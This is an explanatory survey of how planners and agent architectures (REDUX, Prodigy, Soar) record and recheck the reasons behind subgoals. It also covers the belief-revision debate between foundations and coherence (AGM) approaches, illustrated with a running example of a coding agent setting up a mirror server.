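David Wilkins, who built the SIPE planner in the 1980s, described plan rationale as "why the plan is the way it is". He included why each step is in the plan, which steps belong together in a sub-plan that achieves a goal, how long a goal must stay true, and how the abstract levels of the plan connect to the detailed ones. Polyak and Tate divide plan rationale into causality, dependencies and decisions.

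Causal rationale is what each step achieves and for which other step, as in a triangle table or a set of causal links.

Dependency rationale connects parts of the plan to the choices that led to them. Polyak and Tate illustrate it with Philip Hayes's 1975 planner. A robot has to fetch a box from another room and push it next to a second box. The planner decides to reach the first box through Door 1 and, separately, to push it through Door 2. It keeps a graph that links each decision to the steps and further decisions that followed from it. If Door 1 is locked, the planner traces the failed step to the decision to use Door 1, discards only what depended on that decision, and looks for another route. It keeps the plan for pushing the box through Door 2, which chronological backtracking could have discarded. According to the preprint of Polyak and Tate's review, this early work on dependencies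 inspired the first research on truth maintenance.

Decision rationale explains why the planner preferred one option to another. Polyak and Tate found that it was the least-studied kind of rationale, and suggested borrowing from engineering design, where some teams record each question they faced, the options they considered, and the criteria for and against each option. They mention one such system, Remap, which recorded the reasons behind software requirements. Its developers reported that it prevented enough costly errors to outweigh the cost of recording. The review also describes an experiment in which two people planned together over a microphone. They named goals, gave relevant facts and pointed out problems with each other's proposals, rather than simply listing actions.

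Causal links leave out decision rationale. Suppose the coding agent first asked the hosting company to move Thursday's maintenance to another week, and chose to set up a mirror only because the company refused. The link from S3 to T records that the mirror will assure downloads. If the company later becomes willing to move the maintenance, the mirror will still assure downloads and the release will still need them, so every link in the plan holds even though the agent could now send an email instead of building the mirror. As in the example of the borrowed book, the agent can notice this only if it recorded the option it gave up.

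### Keeping the reasons for rejected options

Charles Petrie's REDUX system keeps such records. *Context Maintenance* (Petrie, 1991) argues that the usual applications of truth maintenance systems fail to represent a search in which the planner prefers some options from the start. REDUX therefore tracks whether the reasons for choices and rejections are still valid. *Constrained Decision Revision* (Petrie, 1992) develops a theory of how to revise such decisions step by step, with logistics planning as one intended use.

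A decision in REDUX takes a goal and produces subgoals, values for parts of the design, or both. *Design space navigation as a collaborative aid* (Petrie, 1993) describes a smaller version, Redux′, that coordinated several programs as they designed an aircraft's wiring. Redux′ had no built-in knowledge of wiring. It translated the messages between the design programs into a record of decisions, and notified a program when another program's decision affected its work.

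Redux′ sends one of these notifications to a subtask's owner whenever the subtask no longer has any valid justification. For example, one program may be working out how to clamp a branch of cable when another program removes that branch from the design.

Redux′ distinguishes decisions that can no longer work from those that are just no longer the best. If there isn't enough copper cable in stock, the decision to use it becomes invalid, and so do the subtasks that followed from it. If copper cable has only become more expensive, the design still works, so Redux′ notifies the designer that the reason for choosing copper has changed but leaves the decision in place. Withdrawing it automatically might undo a lot of work for little gain. In the library example, the agent should treat its choice of host for the mirror as invalid if the host goes out of business, but only report the change if a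 cheaper host appears.

Petrie also gives an example in which the reason for rejecting an option no longer holds. One designer chooses standard insulation for a cable, and another wants to route the same cable past the engine. To resolve the conflict, the first designer switches to more expensive heat shielding. Later the second designer moves the cable away from the engine for an unrelated reason. Redux′ has recorded that the first designer chose shielding because the cable's position ruled out standard insulation, so it can report that the shielding is no longer needed. This assumes that the first designer preferred standard insulation and would like to know when it becomes possible again.

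*Combining Constraint Propagation and Backtracking for Distributed Engineering* (Petrie, Jeon and Cutkosky, 1997) gives two purposes for recording why an option was rejected. The record stops the problem solver from repeatedly retrying a failed option, and it shows when the rejection is no longer necessary. The paper demonstrates this on a scheduling puzzle in which four people must arrange meetings in April. Axel first chooses the 7th and the 19th, which requires a third meeting in between, but the two people who must attend it have no suitable date in common. He then rejects that decision and chooses consecutive meetings on the 25th and 26th. The third meeting depended on the rejected decision, so the system, Redux′, stops looking for a date for it. When another participant objects that the 25th is too late, no solution is left until somebody offers to free the 18th. Redux′ detects that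 this may resolve the recorded conflict.

People often don't write down the reasons for their decisions. Goldmann, in *A Model of Planning and Enactment Support in Software Development Projects*, proposes rules that would record the common reasons for them. One rule would record that any decision about a task depends on the task's current inputs. Goldmann applies the Redux model to a project that planned to use a development tool with ready-made components. The tool turns out to be unavailable, so the planner adds tasks for writing those components by hand. If the tool becomes available again, the system should notify the planner, who may still keep the extra tasks if the work is nearly finished. The rules cover single decisions, and Goldmann was still looking for a way to recognise a series of related changes like those in this example.

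### Using the reasons to decide what to watch

Redux′ responds when a program reports a change. An agent working alone has to notice changes itself, and it can't watch everything. Veloso and colleagues extended an existing planner, Prodigy, to monitor only the facts that could alter the reasons for its decisions. It does this while it is still making the plan, which can take days for a holiday or a military operation.

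Whenever the planner adds a step, it creates monitors for the facts that influenced its choice. Some facts led it to prefer one action to another, for example because that action's preconditions were already true. Others determined which objects it would use, as when it chose a truck that was already in the same place as the packages. Others determined which subgoals the step created, because the planner creates subgoals only for preconditions that don't already hold. When one of these facts changes, its monitor suggests a change to the plan.

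A plan-based monitor watches a fact that affects the current plan, such as whether the signing key is secure in the library example. An alternative-based monitor watches a fact that affects an option the planner considered but didn't pursue, such as whether the hosting company in that example is willing to move the maintenance.

Monitors of either class come in three types:

- Subgoal monitors watch preconditions that the planner could bring about by adding steps.
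- Usability-condition monitors watch preconditions outside its control, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter.
- Quantified-condition monitors watch the members of a set. If a plan requires every package in Pittsburgh to be on a truck, the planner has to know when a package arrives or leaves.

Monitors can prompt the planner to consider adding steps, cutting steps or jumping to an alternative, depending on which monitor is triggered and what changed.

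| Monitor type | Change | If it watches the current plan | If it watches an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | condition becomes false | add or jump | |
| Subgoal | condition becomes true | cut | jump |
| Usability condition | condition becomes false | jump | |
| Usability condition | condition becomes true | | jump |
| Quantified condition | set grows | add or jump | |
| Quantified condition | set shrinks | cut | jump |

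The most important change for subgoals that have lost their reason is the cut, which removes steps the plan no longer needs. Part of a plan may exist to make a certain condition true. If the condition becomes true in some other way, the planner can remove those steps.

Before cutting steps, the planner has to check that they play no other role, a requirement that Veloso and colleagues mention only in a footnote. In the library example, this check keeps the mirror and the hosting negotiation in the plan when the agent cuts S2, because S3 also assures downloads for the release.

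All of these monitors check facts about the world, and the planner takes its top goals as given. If the company called off the release, the key might still be insecure and the mirror might still not be running. No monitored condition would have become true, so no monitor would prompt the planner to cut anything from the plan. A quantified-condition monitor comes closer, because when a package leaves Pittsburgh the planner drops the subgoal of loading it, but the top goal still stays the same.

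The 1998 paper also leaves open how the planner should respond to a monitor. A suggestion to jump may not be worth following if the current plan is nearly complete, and Veloso and colleagues were still developing a method for judging this.

### What the monitoring experiments found

Veloso and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. The first used an artificial problem in which the planner had to build a chain of steps. Each step needed the result of the step before it and one of two interchangeable objects, only the first of which was ready at the start. The experimenters varied the chain from 1 to 30 steps. After 0, 10 or 20 rounds of planning, they made the second object ready and supplied the result that the last step needed. The last step was then enough to reach the goal, so the earlier steps were no longer needed.

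When the world didn't change, planning time increased with the length of the chain. When it did change, the monitors led the planner to the one-step solution, and planning finished sooner. The planner saved less time if the change came after 20 rounds than after 10, because by then it had already done much of the unnecessary planning. The paper plots these times as curves but doesn't give the numbers.

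In another experiment, both objects were ready at the start, but the planner had no way to make either one ready again. The experimenters then made the first object unusable. With monitoring, the planner switched to the second object and produced a correct plan. Without monitoring, its plan still relied on the first. Both plans had the same number of steps, so monitoring here prevented a mistake but didn't shorten the plan.

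The third set of examples came from military planning, where one goal was to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. When a monitor detected a new crossing, the planner added a subgoal to destroy it. When a crossing was disabled by other means, the planner removed its steps for that crossing.

The planner made cuts correctly, but the timed experiment tested jumping to an alternative and didn't measure how much a cut saves. Monitoring the conditions added very little overhead in these small problems. Veloso and colleagues expected the overhead to matter more with many monitors, and were working on ways to rank them.

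### Monitoring the explanation behind a goal

In Prodigy, a person supplies the top goals. An agent that sets its own goals can also monitor its reasons for setting them. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) describes such an agent for the video game Minecraft. In one example, the agent's health drops unexpectedly. It can't see why, so a program called DiscoverHistory works out events that would explain the drop. The possible explanations are that a skeleton archer is nearby or that the agent has set off an arrow trap.

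The agent has a general goal of dealing with the problem, and forms a subgoal for each explanation: get rid of the skeleton, or get rid of the trap. It ranks the explanations, for instance by how likely or how dangerous they are, and starts on the subgoal for the first. For each explanation it also creates a goal monitor, which is a triple

(p, gₐ, g),

where p is an unobserved fact that the explanation assumes, gₐ is the general goal and g is the subgoal based on that explanation. If the agent later observes p, it switches to g. If it comes to believe that p is false, it removes g, and if it was pursuing g it moves on to the next subgoal of gₐ. When no subgoals are left, it drops gₐ.

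The library example has the same structure if the agent decided to replace the key because of a suspicious download. Either a leaked key or an employee signing files from a new computer would explain the download. A goal monitor on S2 would watch the assumption that the key leaked. If the agent found out that an employee was responsible, it would drop S2 and perhaps register the new computer.

To test the monitors, Dannenhauer and colleagues told the agent to collect seven pieces of wood on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. Each grid had seven trees, whose positions the agent knew, five hidden skeletons, and zero, two, four or six hidden traps. The team randomly generated 50 problems for each number of traps. The agent had three lives. It began with 30 health points and lost two whenever an arrow hit it. Its score was the number of trees it harvested.

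The experiment compared three agents on the same problems. The first made a plan at the start and ignored attacks. The second explained each attack and set a goal in response, but didn't monitor the explanation. The third also explained each attack and set a goal in response, but it had goal monitors.

Without traps, the two agents that explained attacks scored almost the same, because their first guess, a skeleton, was right. As the number of traps increased, the agent with goal monitors did better overall. When it found no skeleton, or saw evidence of a trap, it switched to disarming the trap. The agent without monitors kept looking for a skeleton and died before it dealt with the traps. With six traps, it did slightly worse than the agent that ignored attacks.

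The result with six traps is the most useful for judging whether agents should recheck their reasons. The agent without monitors had a reason for its goal when it adopted it, but it never rechecked the goal and would have done better with none. However, the experiment favoured monitoring, because more traps meant more attacks for which the agent's first explanation was wrong, and an agent that can't revise its first explanation will do badly under those conditions.

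The agent also considers only the explanations that DiscoverHistory generates. In Minecraft, hunger and lava can reduce health too, but the experiment included only skeletons and traps. If hunger were the cause, the agent could rule out both of its explanations and, with none left, would drop the goal of dealing with the problem while its health was still falling.

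## Removing whole subtasks when their support changes: the Soar architecture

A goal monitor checks the explanation that led an agent to set a goal. While working on the goal, the agent reaches further conclusions, which can depend on facts that weren't part of that explanation. Soar, an agent-building system from the early 1980s, records the outside facts that its work on each subtask depends on and abandons the whole subtask when one of them changes.

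*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the fixed machinery that all Soar agents share. A designer adds the knowledge for a particular task as if-then rules. When an agent selects a step that no rule can carry out directly, such as fetching an object, it opens a subtask with its own memory. That subtask may open another, forming a stack in which each subtask can read the memories above it. When a subtask ends, Soar deletes its memory and every subtask below it, but keeps any results that the subtask passed up.

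### Conclusions that outlast their reasons

Rules derive much of what a subtask's memory contains. Soar removes a derived item as soon as its rule's conditions no longer hold, as a truth maintenance system would. Other items have to persist. When an agent counts, for example, it replaces each total with the next, so the new total can't depend on the old one remaining in memory. An agent may also need to reason from a hypothesis, or remember something it can no longer see.

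In *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, Wray and Laird (2003) call these persistent items assumptions. But the items are closer to the premises in Doyle's system, because they stay in memory until a rule removes them or the subtask ends. A problem arises when a persistent item depends on facts higher in the stack and those facts change.

In one example, which happened in an experimental system, an agent is building a tower with block 1 on block 2 and block 2 on block 3. It has to move block 2 to the table to reach block 3. The subtask of putting block 2 down finds an empty space and stores its location as a persistent item. Then something knocks block 3 into that space. The agent's memory still records the space as empty, so the agent tries to put block 2 where block 3 now is.

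The other example comes from TacAir-Soar, whose agents fly simulated military aircraft. These agents have over 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. When a patrol meets enemy aircraft and its orders allow deadly force, the lead pilot counts both sides. It attacks offensively if its own side has at least as many aircraft, and defensively if it is outnumbered. The agent must store the count because it has to decide which aircraft are relevant and remember those it has already classified. If an enemy then flees and the sides become equal, the stored count is wrong. The agent continues its defensive attack, while other pilots on its side may expect an offensive one.

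The agent adopted the defensive attack as a subgoal because it believed the enemy had more aircraft, and that reason no longer holds. Wray and Laird (1998), in *Ensuring Reasoning Consistency in Hierarchical Architectures*, call such a subtask "unsituated" with respect to the levels above it.

### Four ways to keep a subtask consistent

The designer can write rules that remove persistent items when they become wrong. For the patrol, one rule would have to discard everything based on the number of enemy aircraft whenever that number changed. These rules must cover every way a fact at one level can affect an item at another, so the designer can't work on one subtask at a time. Wray and Laird found that writing these rules for TacAir-Soar took a lot of effort. They also found that designers miss cases, and that the resulting failures are hard to understand or reproduce.

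Soar could instead record a justification for each persistent item, listing the higher-level facts that led to it. When one of those facts changes, Soar removes only the items that depend on it. *Maintaining Consistency in Hierarchical Reasoning* (Wray and Laird, 1998) introduced this method as assumption justification. It is the most precise of the four, but it needs a lot of bookkeeping. If one item replaces another, the system has to keep the old one in case the reason for the replacement no longer holds. If an item gains a second justification, the system has to check that justification before removing the item.

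Members of the Soar group tried assumption justification in a flight simulator. The agent needed at least twice as much time as the original. Some manoeuvres lasted minutes, during which the stored justifications accumulated and used a lot of memory. The group gave up on the method.

A third method keeps one record for the whole subtask, called the support set, which lists the facts higher up the stack that the subtask depends on. Earlier versions of Soar fixed the support set when the subtask began, and removed the subtask if anything in the set changed. The Procedural Reasoning System, another agent architecture, did the same with a set that the designer wrote. A fixed set works if the subtask uses no other outside facts, but if it does, the agent won't notice when they change. A designer could add every fact that might matter, but the agent would then remove subtasks after changes that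 didn't affect them.

Wray and Laird's preferred method, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, also keeps one support set for each subtask but adds to it as the subtask reasons. Whenever the agent stores a persistent item, the method adds the higher-level facts that the item depends on. If any member of the set changes, Soar removes the subtask and everything below it. Soar 8 included the method, and the current Soar manual calls the support set the Goal Dependency Set.

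### How the support set grows

The method runs whenever the agent stores a persistent item in a subtask. It goes through the items that the agent used to derive the new one, and treats each as follows:

1. If the item is higher up the stack, add it to the support set.
2. If it is a derived item in the same subtask and the method has not inspected it before, apply the same procedure to the items behind it, and then mark it as inspected.
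3. Otherwise, skip it.

The architecture can skip a persistent item in the same subtask because it added the facts behind that item when the agent stored it. For the same reason, it can skip an item it has already inspected.

Suppose the coding agent in the library example opens a subtask for S3 (setting up a mirror) because of Thursday's maintenance. The support set starts as {T, B2}. Higher up the stack, the agent has the list of files to publish (F), the expected number of downloads (U) and the budget (M). Within the subtask, one rule derives the total size of the files from F, and another derives the daily traffic from that size and U. The support set doesn't change yet, because Soar would update both figures automatically if F or U changed.

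The agent then chooses a server based on the daily traffic and the budget, and stores the choice as a persistent item. The method adds M to the set, inspects the daily traffic, adds U, inspects the total size, and adds F. The set is now {T, B2, M, U, F}. Next, the agent stores a server configuration based on the chosen server and the total size. The method adds nothing for this step, because the server choice is a persistent item in the same subtask and the method has already inspected the total size.

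If the team now drops half the files from the release, F changes and Soar removes the subtask. With a fixed set of {T, B2}, the agent would keep configuring a server that is too large.

The method inspects each item in a subtask at most once. A subtask with n items therefore needs at most n inspections in total, however many persistent items the agent stores, so the cost is linear in n. Assumption justification gives every item its own list of higher-level facts, which it assembles from the lists of earlier items. The nth item may require merging n − 1 lists, so the worst-case cost for the whole subtask grows as

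1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2,

which is quadratic. For a subtask with 100 items, that is 5,050 steps compared with 100.

The method has less overhead because it keeps less information. The support set records that something in the subtask depends on F, but not which items do, so the agent can't determine which items to keep when F changes.

### Losing work that was still valid

In the patrol example, the agent loses its entire count when one enemy flees. If it still needs a count, it has to start again, even though most of the aircraft it had classified are still there. Wray and Laird call this regeneration and consider it the main drawback of their method.

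Wray and Laird argue that the loss should usually be small. Designers divide a task into subtasks that are mostly independent of each other. The items within a well-chosen subtask should then depend on much the same facts, so a change that invalidates one will probably invalidate the rest. If the agent has to keep repeating a subtask, the subtask may combine unrelated work, and the designer should split it. Wray and Laird found this useful for debugging, but they concede that regeneration "could be debilitating" in a task that doesn't divide into nearly independent parts.

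The method also handles multiple reasons badly. S3 originally had two, the key replacement and Thursday's maintenance. Suppose the agent stores an item in S3 because of the key replacement, and later finds that the maintenance supports the same item. Both reasons go into the support set. When the agent learns that the leaked key belonged to another project, Soar removes S3, and S4 with it, although the maintenance is still a sufficient reason for both. A truth maintenance system would have kept them. The agent will open S3 again because of the maintenance, but it will have lost the work it had already done in both subtasks.

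A subtask is also a poor place to remember anything. If the agent stores an aircraft's altitude at a particular moment in a subtask, the next change in altitude removes the subtask and the memory with it. The agent has to keep such items in the top-level task, which has no support set because there is no task above it. Items there never disappear automatically, so the method doesn't protect them from going out of date, and the designer must again write rules to remove them. According to the manual, most persistent items in many Soar systems belong at the top level, especially when the agent works in a changing environment.

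### What the experiments measured

Wray and Laird compared agents that used growing support sets with agents that others had built for the fixed-set version of Soar. They kept the same subtasks and changed the rules only where the new agents would otherwise have behaved incorrectly. They counted rules as a rough measure of the designer's effort, and recorded how often rules fired and how much processor time the agents used.

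In the first domain, an agent built the three-block tower from each of 981 starting positions. Wray and Laird expected little benefit here, since nothing moved the blocks unexpectedly. The second domain was a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, in which a lead pilot and a wing pilot flew a patrol for ten simulated minutes and intercepted an enemy. Wray and Laird ran this scenario 99 times. In each run, they picked one pilot at random to log data and used only the other's performance figures, because logging slowed the agents down.

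Each cell in the table gives the figure for the fixed set first, then the figure for the growing set. All figures except the number of rules are averages.

| Agent | Rules | Rule firings | Commands sent | Processor time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower builder | 188 → 175 | 720 → 856 | not reported | 413 → 392 |
| Lead pilot | 591 → 539 | 2,438 → 2,064 | 109 → 143 | 1,683 → 1,030 |
| Wing pilot | 591 → 539 | 16,540 → 6,321 | 1,704 → 869 | 12,576 → 2,175 |

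The new agents needed 7 to 9 per cent fewer rules. Converting the pilots took 235 rule changes, but Wray and Laird expect a designer who started with the new method to avoid most of that work.

The tower builder often had to restart subtasks. The number of decisions (Soar's term for selecting a step) rose from 87 to 141 per tower. Processor time still fell slightly, because the new rules happened to be quicker to match against memory. Wray and Laird don't expect that time saving to carry over to other tasks.

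The wing pilot's large improvement had another cause. In the old agent, a subtask had no access to the steering commands that other subtasks had issued, so the wing pilot sometimes sent the same command twice. The new method forced the designers to store commands at the top level, where every subtask could read them, and the duplicates stopped. Moving the commands explains much of the improvement, so the improvement isn't good evidence for removing subtasks when their support changes.

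The new agent was slower to fire missiles, taking 0.95 seconds on average once an enemy came within range, compared with 0.27 seconds for the old one. The designers had split the launch into several subtasks that the agent had to select one at a time, and it restarted some of them as the aircraft moved. Wray and Laird say that the extra time went partly into more accurate aim, and that no enemies escaped because of the delay.

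At first, the new method caused a worse failure. The subtask of firing a missile could start only if no missile was already in the air. It included pressing the button and then waiting a few seconds for the missile to clear the aircraft. Once the missile was in the air, the starting condition no longer held, so Soar removed the subtask before the agent had finished waiting. The agent therefore didn't recognise that it had a missile to guide. It started the subtask again and eventually fired every missile it had, without success. The designers fixed this by making the wait a separate subtask that depends on a missile being in the air. The conditions for starting a subtask can differ from those for continuing it, and an agent that treats them as the same may abandon a subtask because it has made progress.

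Wray and Laird also put both tower builders in the situation with the moved block. The old agent failed because its designer had assumed that blocks don't move by themselves. The new agent had no rules for this case either, but it dropped the subtask of putting block 3 on the table, since block 3 was already there, and stacked block 2 on block 3. This is the most direct evidence that the method prevents an agent from pursuing a subtask after the reason for it has gone, but it is a single demonstration. The larger experiments measured effort and speed, not how often either kind of agent continued with a pointless subtask.

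### Sequences that must not stop halfway

Soar removes a subtask regardless of what the agent is doing. If the removal interrupts a missile launch, the aircraft may move out of position before the agent can resume, and the agent then has to steer back before it can fire.

The designer could run the launch in the top-level task, where no change would remove it. Wray and Laird recommend this only as a last resort, because it gives up the division into subtasks. They prefer to have the agent copy the relevant facts into the top-level memory just before the launch. The launch subtask reads only the copies, which stay the same when the real situation changes. After the launch, another rule deletes the copies.

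Wray and Laird describe the copies as a deliberate commitment not to be interrupted. While the copies exist, the agent works from information that may be out of date. The designer must also decide in advance which sequences need them.

### The cook and the stove

Wray and Laird consider cleanup a more critical problem. If a child gets hurt while someone is cooking dinner, the cook should turn off the stove before leaving for the hospital. An agent that just dropped the cooking subtask for the more urgent one would leave the burner on. The roboticist Erann Gat described this in 1991 as the "Wesson Oil" problem.

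The difficulty is greatest when the change happens far up the stack. If the cook were only switching dishes, some later step would probably involve the stove, but after an emergency the agent may never return to cooking. Soar has also deleted the subtask's memory, which may have held the only record that the burner was on.

Wray and Laird's answer is to record unfinished tasks at the top level. When the agent lights the burner, it stores that fact there. If the cooking subtask disappears, a top-level rule detects the unfinished task and selects the right cleanup action. The designer has to identify every activity that needs cleanup and write the rules for it. Wray and Laird say that neither interruption nor cleanup had caused problems in several recent agents, but they give no measurements.

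In the library example, the agent may already have rented a server when the maintenance is cancelled. Dropping S3 and S4 is still correct, but the rental continues until somebody cancels it. Cancelling the rental is a new subgoal, and the reason for it is that the agent rented the server for a subgoal that no longer exists. If the agent deletes everything it stored under S3, it also deletes that reason. An agent whose tool calls have side effects therefore needs to keep a record of its actions after it drops the subgoals they served.

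### Reconsidering instead of removing

In a footnote, Wray and Laird suggest that a changed support set could prompt the agent to deliberate instead of removing the subtask immediately. The cook could then turn off the stove before leaving, and the pilot could finish a launch that was nearly complete. The monitors that Veloso and colleagues built for planners already worked this way, suggesting a change and leaving the planner to decide. A planner first has to work out which part of the plan the change affects, whereas a support set already identifies the affected subtask.

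Soar removes subtasks automatically because Wray and Laird assume that rebuilding one usually takes less work than deciding whether and how to repair it. This is plausible when rebuilding means firing stored rules again, but less so for an agent built on a language model, which may have to repeat searches and generate a lot of text to recover what it dropped.

Agents of this kind have adopted parts of Soar's design separately. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with recent language-model systems. Some of the systems it reviews diagnose a failure and choose a way to recover, others can branch and revert, and others learn from failures. None of the systems it reviews combines these as Soar does, by opening a protected subtask for a specific kind of failure, returning the result and learning a rule from it.

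One recent system withdraws work in a way that is closer to the method the Soar group abandoned. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a research agent that keeps a graph of its claims, assumptions, plans and draft passages. When new evidence undermines something the agent had committed to, the agent uses the graph to undo only the parts that depended on that commitment.

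## Whether reasons need to be kept at all: the dispute in belief revision

Truth maintenance systems, planners and Soar all use time and memory to record reasons. The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), and Peter Gärdenfors, in a 1990 article, argued that a rational thinker doesn't need such records. Their subject was belief revision, the theory of how a set of beliefs should change when a thinker adds a belief or gives one up. Doyle's 1992 paper sets out their objections and answers them, partly to defend his own system.

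On the foundations approach, a thinker keeps a belief only while some recorded reason supports it. On the coherence approach, thinkers keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, wherever it came from. Suppose the coding agent in the library example believes that the hosting company's office opens at nine, which it read on a website that turns out to be unreliable. The foundations approach says the agent should drop the belief unless it has another reason for it, while the coherence approach says it should keep the belief until something conflicts with it.

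### Giving up as little as possible

The best-known coherence theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In its standard form, an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences K that includes everything that follows logically from them. K can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + a, adds the sentence a and whatever follows from it, even if the result is contradictory.
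- Contraction, K − a, removes a, along with enough other sentences that a no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * a, adds a and keeps the set consistent.

Revision combines the other two:

K * a = (K − not-a) + a.

To accept that the key never leaked, the agent first gives up the belief that it did and then adds the new one.

Contraction is the difficult step, because there is usually more than one way to do it. To stop believing "the key leaked and maintenance is due on Thursday", the agent can give up either half. Under AGM, the change should be as small as possible, but neither choice is smaller than the other. The theory therefore sets conditions that any rational contraction must meet, and several contractions can meet them.

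Gärdenfors traced the choice to entrenchment, an order of sentences by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Write a ≤ b if b is at least as entrenched as a, and a < b if it is more entrenched. If a entails b, then a ≤ b, because the agent can't give up b and keep a. "a and b" is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. Sentences that the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. When the agent gives up a, which must not be a logical truth, it keeps another belief b if and only if

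a < (a or b).

### Oscar's hat

An entrenchment order doesn't mention reasons, but Gärdenfors showed that it can do some of their work. In his example, an agent believes that it is raining (r), that if it is raining Oscar wears his hat, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat (h). The agent then gives up r. Whether it should also give up h depends on two other sentences that it believes:

- "r or h", which amounts to "if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat anyway".
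- "r or not h", which amounts to "if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining".

The sentences "r or h" and "r or not h" are together equivalent to r, so r is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two. The agent keeps h only if "r or h" is more entrenched than r. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, "r or not h" is the more entrenched sentence, so r has the same rank as "r or h" and the agent gives up h. If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, "r or h" is the more entrenched sentence, so it outranks r and the agent keeps h.

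The same method works for the mirror site. Let k be the belief that the key leaked, and n the belief that the release needs a mirror. The agent also believes that maintenance is due on Thursday, and that maintenance would make a mirror necessary. Those two beliefs entail n, and therefore "k or n". If the agent holds both of them more firmly than k, it must also hold "k or n" more firmly than k, so it still believes that the release needs a mirror after it gives up k. A truth maintenance system reaches the same result from a list of reasons.

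The order gives the right answer here because it already reflects the maintenance. Once the company cancels the maintenance, the agent needs a new order, and AGM has no rule for producing one.

Gärdenfors also hoped to define reasons in terms of entrenchment, which would make separate records unnecessary. He considered a definition, based on work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, on which a is a reason for b if the agent believes both and would stop believing b if it gave up a. Gärdenfors noticed that this definition allows reasons to be circular. Doyle adds that it fails when a belief has several reasons. At the start of the library example, the leaked key and the maintenance each justify the mirror. If the agent gives up either one, the other still justifies the mirror, so neither counts as a reason under this definition.

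The definition also covers only what the agent currently believes. Once the agent thinks the key never leaked, the leak is no longer a reason for anything, whereas a truth maintenance system keeps the unused reason. These objections hold against Gärdenfors's definition, but they don't rule out a better one. Doyle also sketches the opposite reduction, in which a ≤ b if removing every reason for b would also remove a, but he doesn't claim to have completed it.

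### Do thinkers need to remember their reasons?

Harman's first objection came from psychology. Experiments had found that people rarely remember why they believe something, and often keep a belief after its original evidence has been discredited. He concluded that people don't keep track of how their beliefs justify each other.

Doyle accepts that his system is a poor model of people but replies that he never meant it to be one. He argues that engineers want a method that works, and that people may prefer a program that reasons differently from them if it gets better results. He also points out that a program can record reasons without consulting them at every step. This reply succeeds for software agents. The experiments might support keeping records, since people without them went on believing things after the evidence was gone.

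It is less clear that people forget the reasons for their goals in the same way. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky remarks that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they devised themselves. This is only a casual observation, and it doesn't cover plans people receive from others, like the regulations in Merton's account of officials.

Harman's second objection was that the foundations approach requires people to give up too many beliefs. He held that people may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to", and that failing to remember a reason for it does not count as one.

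Doyle answers by turning this principle into a reason. In the notation of his system, it is

({}, {a has been directly challenged}, a).

The inlist is empty, so belief a holds by default, and it loses this support if someone challenges it. A system that added such a reason whenever it first accepted a belief would behave as Harman recommends. The reply succeeds, but accepting it also means accepting that a belief may reasonably outlast its original evidence. The remaining choice is practical, because a designer can give the default reason to some items and not others.

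### Whether records cost more than they save

Gärdenfors wrote that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He thought the benefit was small because people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs stay justified.

Doyle objects that Gärdenfors gave no figures for the resources needed to keep reasons and didn't compare them with the resources needed for entrenchment. A known way of storing an entrenchment order generally takes space that grows exponentially with the number of beliefs, so 20 independent beliefs could require about a million entries. The agent would also have to update the order whenever its reasons changed. If the order contained all the information in the reasons, an agent could compute any revision by translating its reasons into an order and revising with that. Unless the translation took a lot of computation, updating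 orders couldn't take much less computation than updating reasons. Doyle admits that he can't analyse the resources needed precisely.

Someone also has to supply the order of preference among beliefs. People prefer one belief to another because it is more recent, more specific, more probable or from a better authority. Each of these criteria leaves some pairs of beliefs unranked, and the criteria often conflict. Doyle compares combining them to combining votes, which Arrow's theorem shows no method can do while meeting all of a short list of reasonable requirements. A reason is easier to supply, because the program has just used it to draw a conclusion.

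A later algorithm has a version for each approach. Natasha Alechina and colleagues designed it for simple rule-based agents, and *Plan-belief Revision in Jason* (Jensen and Villadsen, 2015) extended it to agents that exchange plans as well as beliefs. To give up a belief, the agent deletes it and also gives up the least preferred item in each of its justifications, so that it can't derive the belief again. The foundations version then removes anything that has lost its last justification, a step the AGM version skips.

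The running time in both versions is proportional to kr + n, where k is the largest number of items in a justification, r is the number of justifications that cite other items, and n is the number of beliefs. With 100 beliefs and 200 such justifications of up to three items each, that is about 700 steps. Even the AGM version uses the recorded justifications to find which items would bring the unwanted belief back. This supports Doyle's claim that reasons are the practical way to implement either approach, at least for agents whose beliefs and rules are this simple.

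Jensen and Villadsen also include the plan in each justification. If a conclusion turns out to be wrong, the agent can give up the plan that produced it and keep the facts the plan started from. With a subgoal, the agent would give up the belief that the subgoal helps its parent but keep the evidence about the situation.

The reply about overhead succeeds against AGM, but an agent that kept neither reasons nor a detailed order would have less overhead than either approach. The reply also does not answer the other half of Gärdenfors's argument, that justifications rarely fail. If so, an agent will rarely use its records of them, and whether they are worth keeping depends on how much harm a failure does.

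### Why a subgoal has a weaker claim to stay

Suppose a designer gave the mirror site Harman's default reason:

({}, {S3 has been directly challenged}, S3).

The agent would then keep S3 after both of its justifications had failed, because news about a key or a maintenance schedule isn't a direct challenge to the mirror. The default reason doesn't include a parent goal, so in effect it makes S3 a top goal.

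The default is more reasonable for beliefs than for subgoals because a belief can be true even if the evidence for it is discredited. The hosting company's office may well open at nine even if the website was unreliable. The mirror, in contrast, has no value apart from its purpose. Keeping an extra belief also takes almost no resources, while S3 and S4 take working time and perhaps money for as long as the agent pursues them.

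The absence of trouble is also weaker evidence for a subgoal than for a belief. A false belief leads to false predictions, so an agent that acts on it has some chance of discovering the error. A pointless subgoal, like the hosting negotiation, can succeed without any failed prediction.

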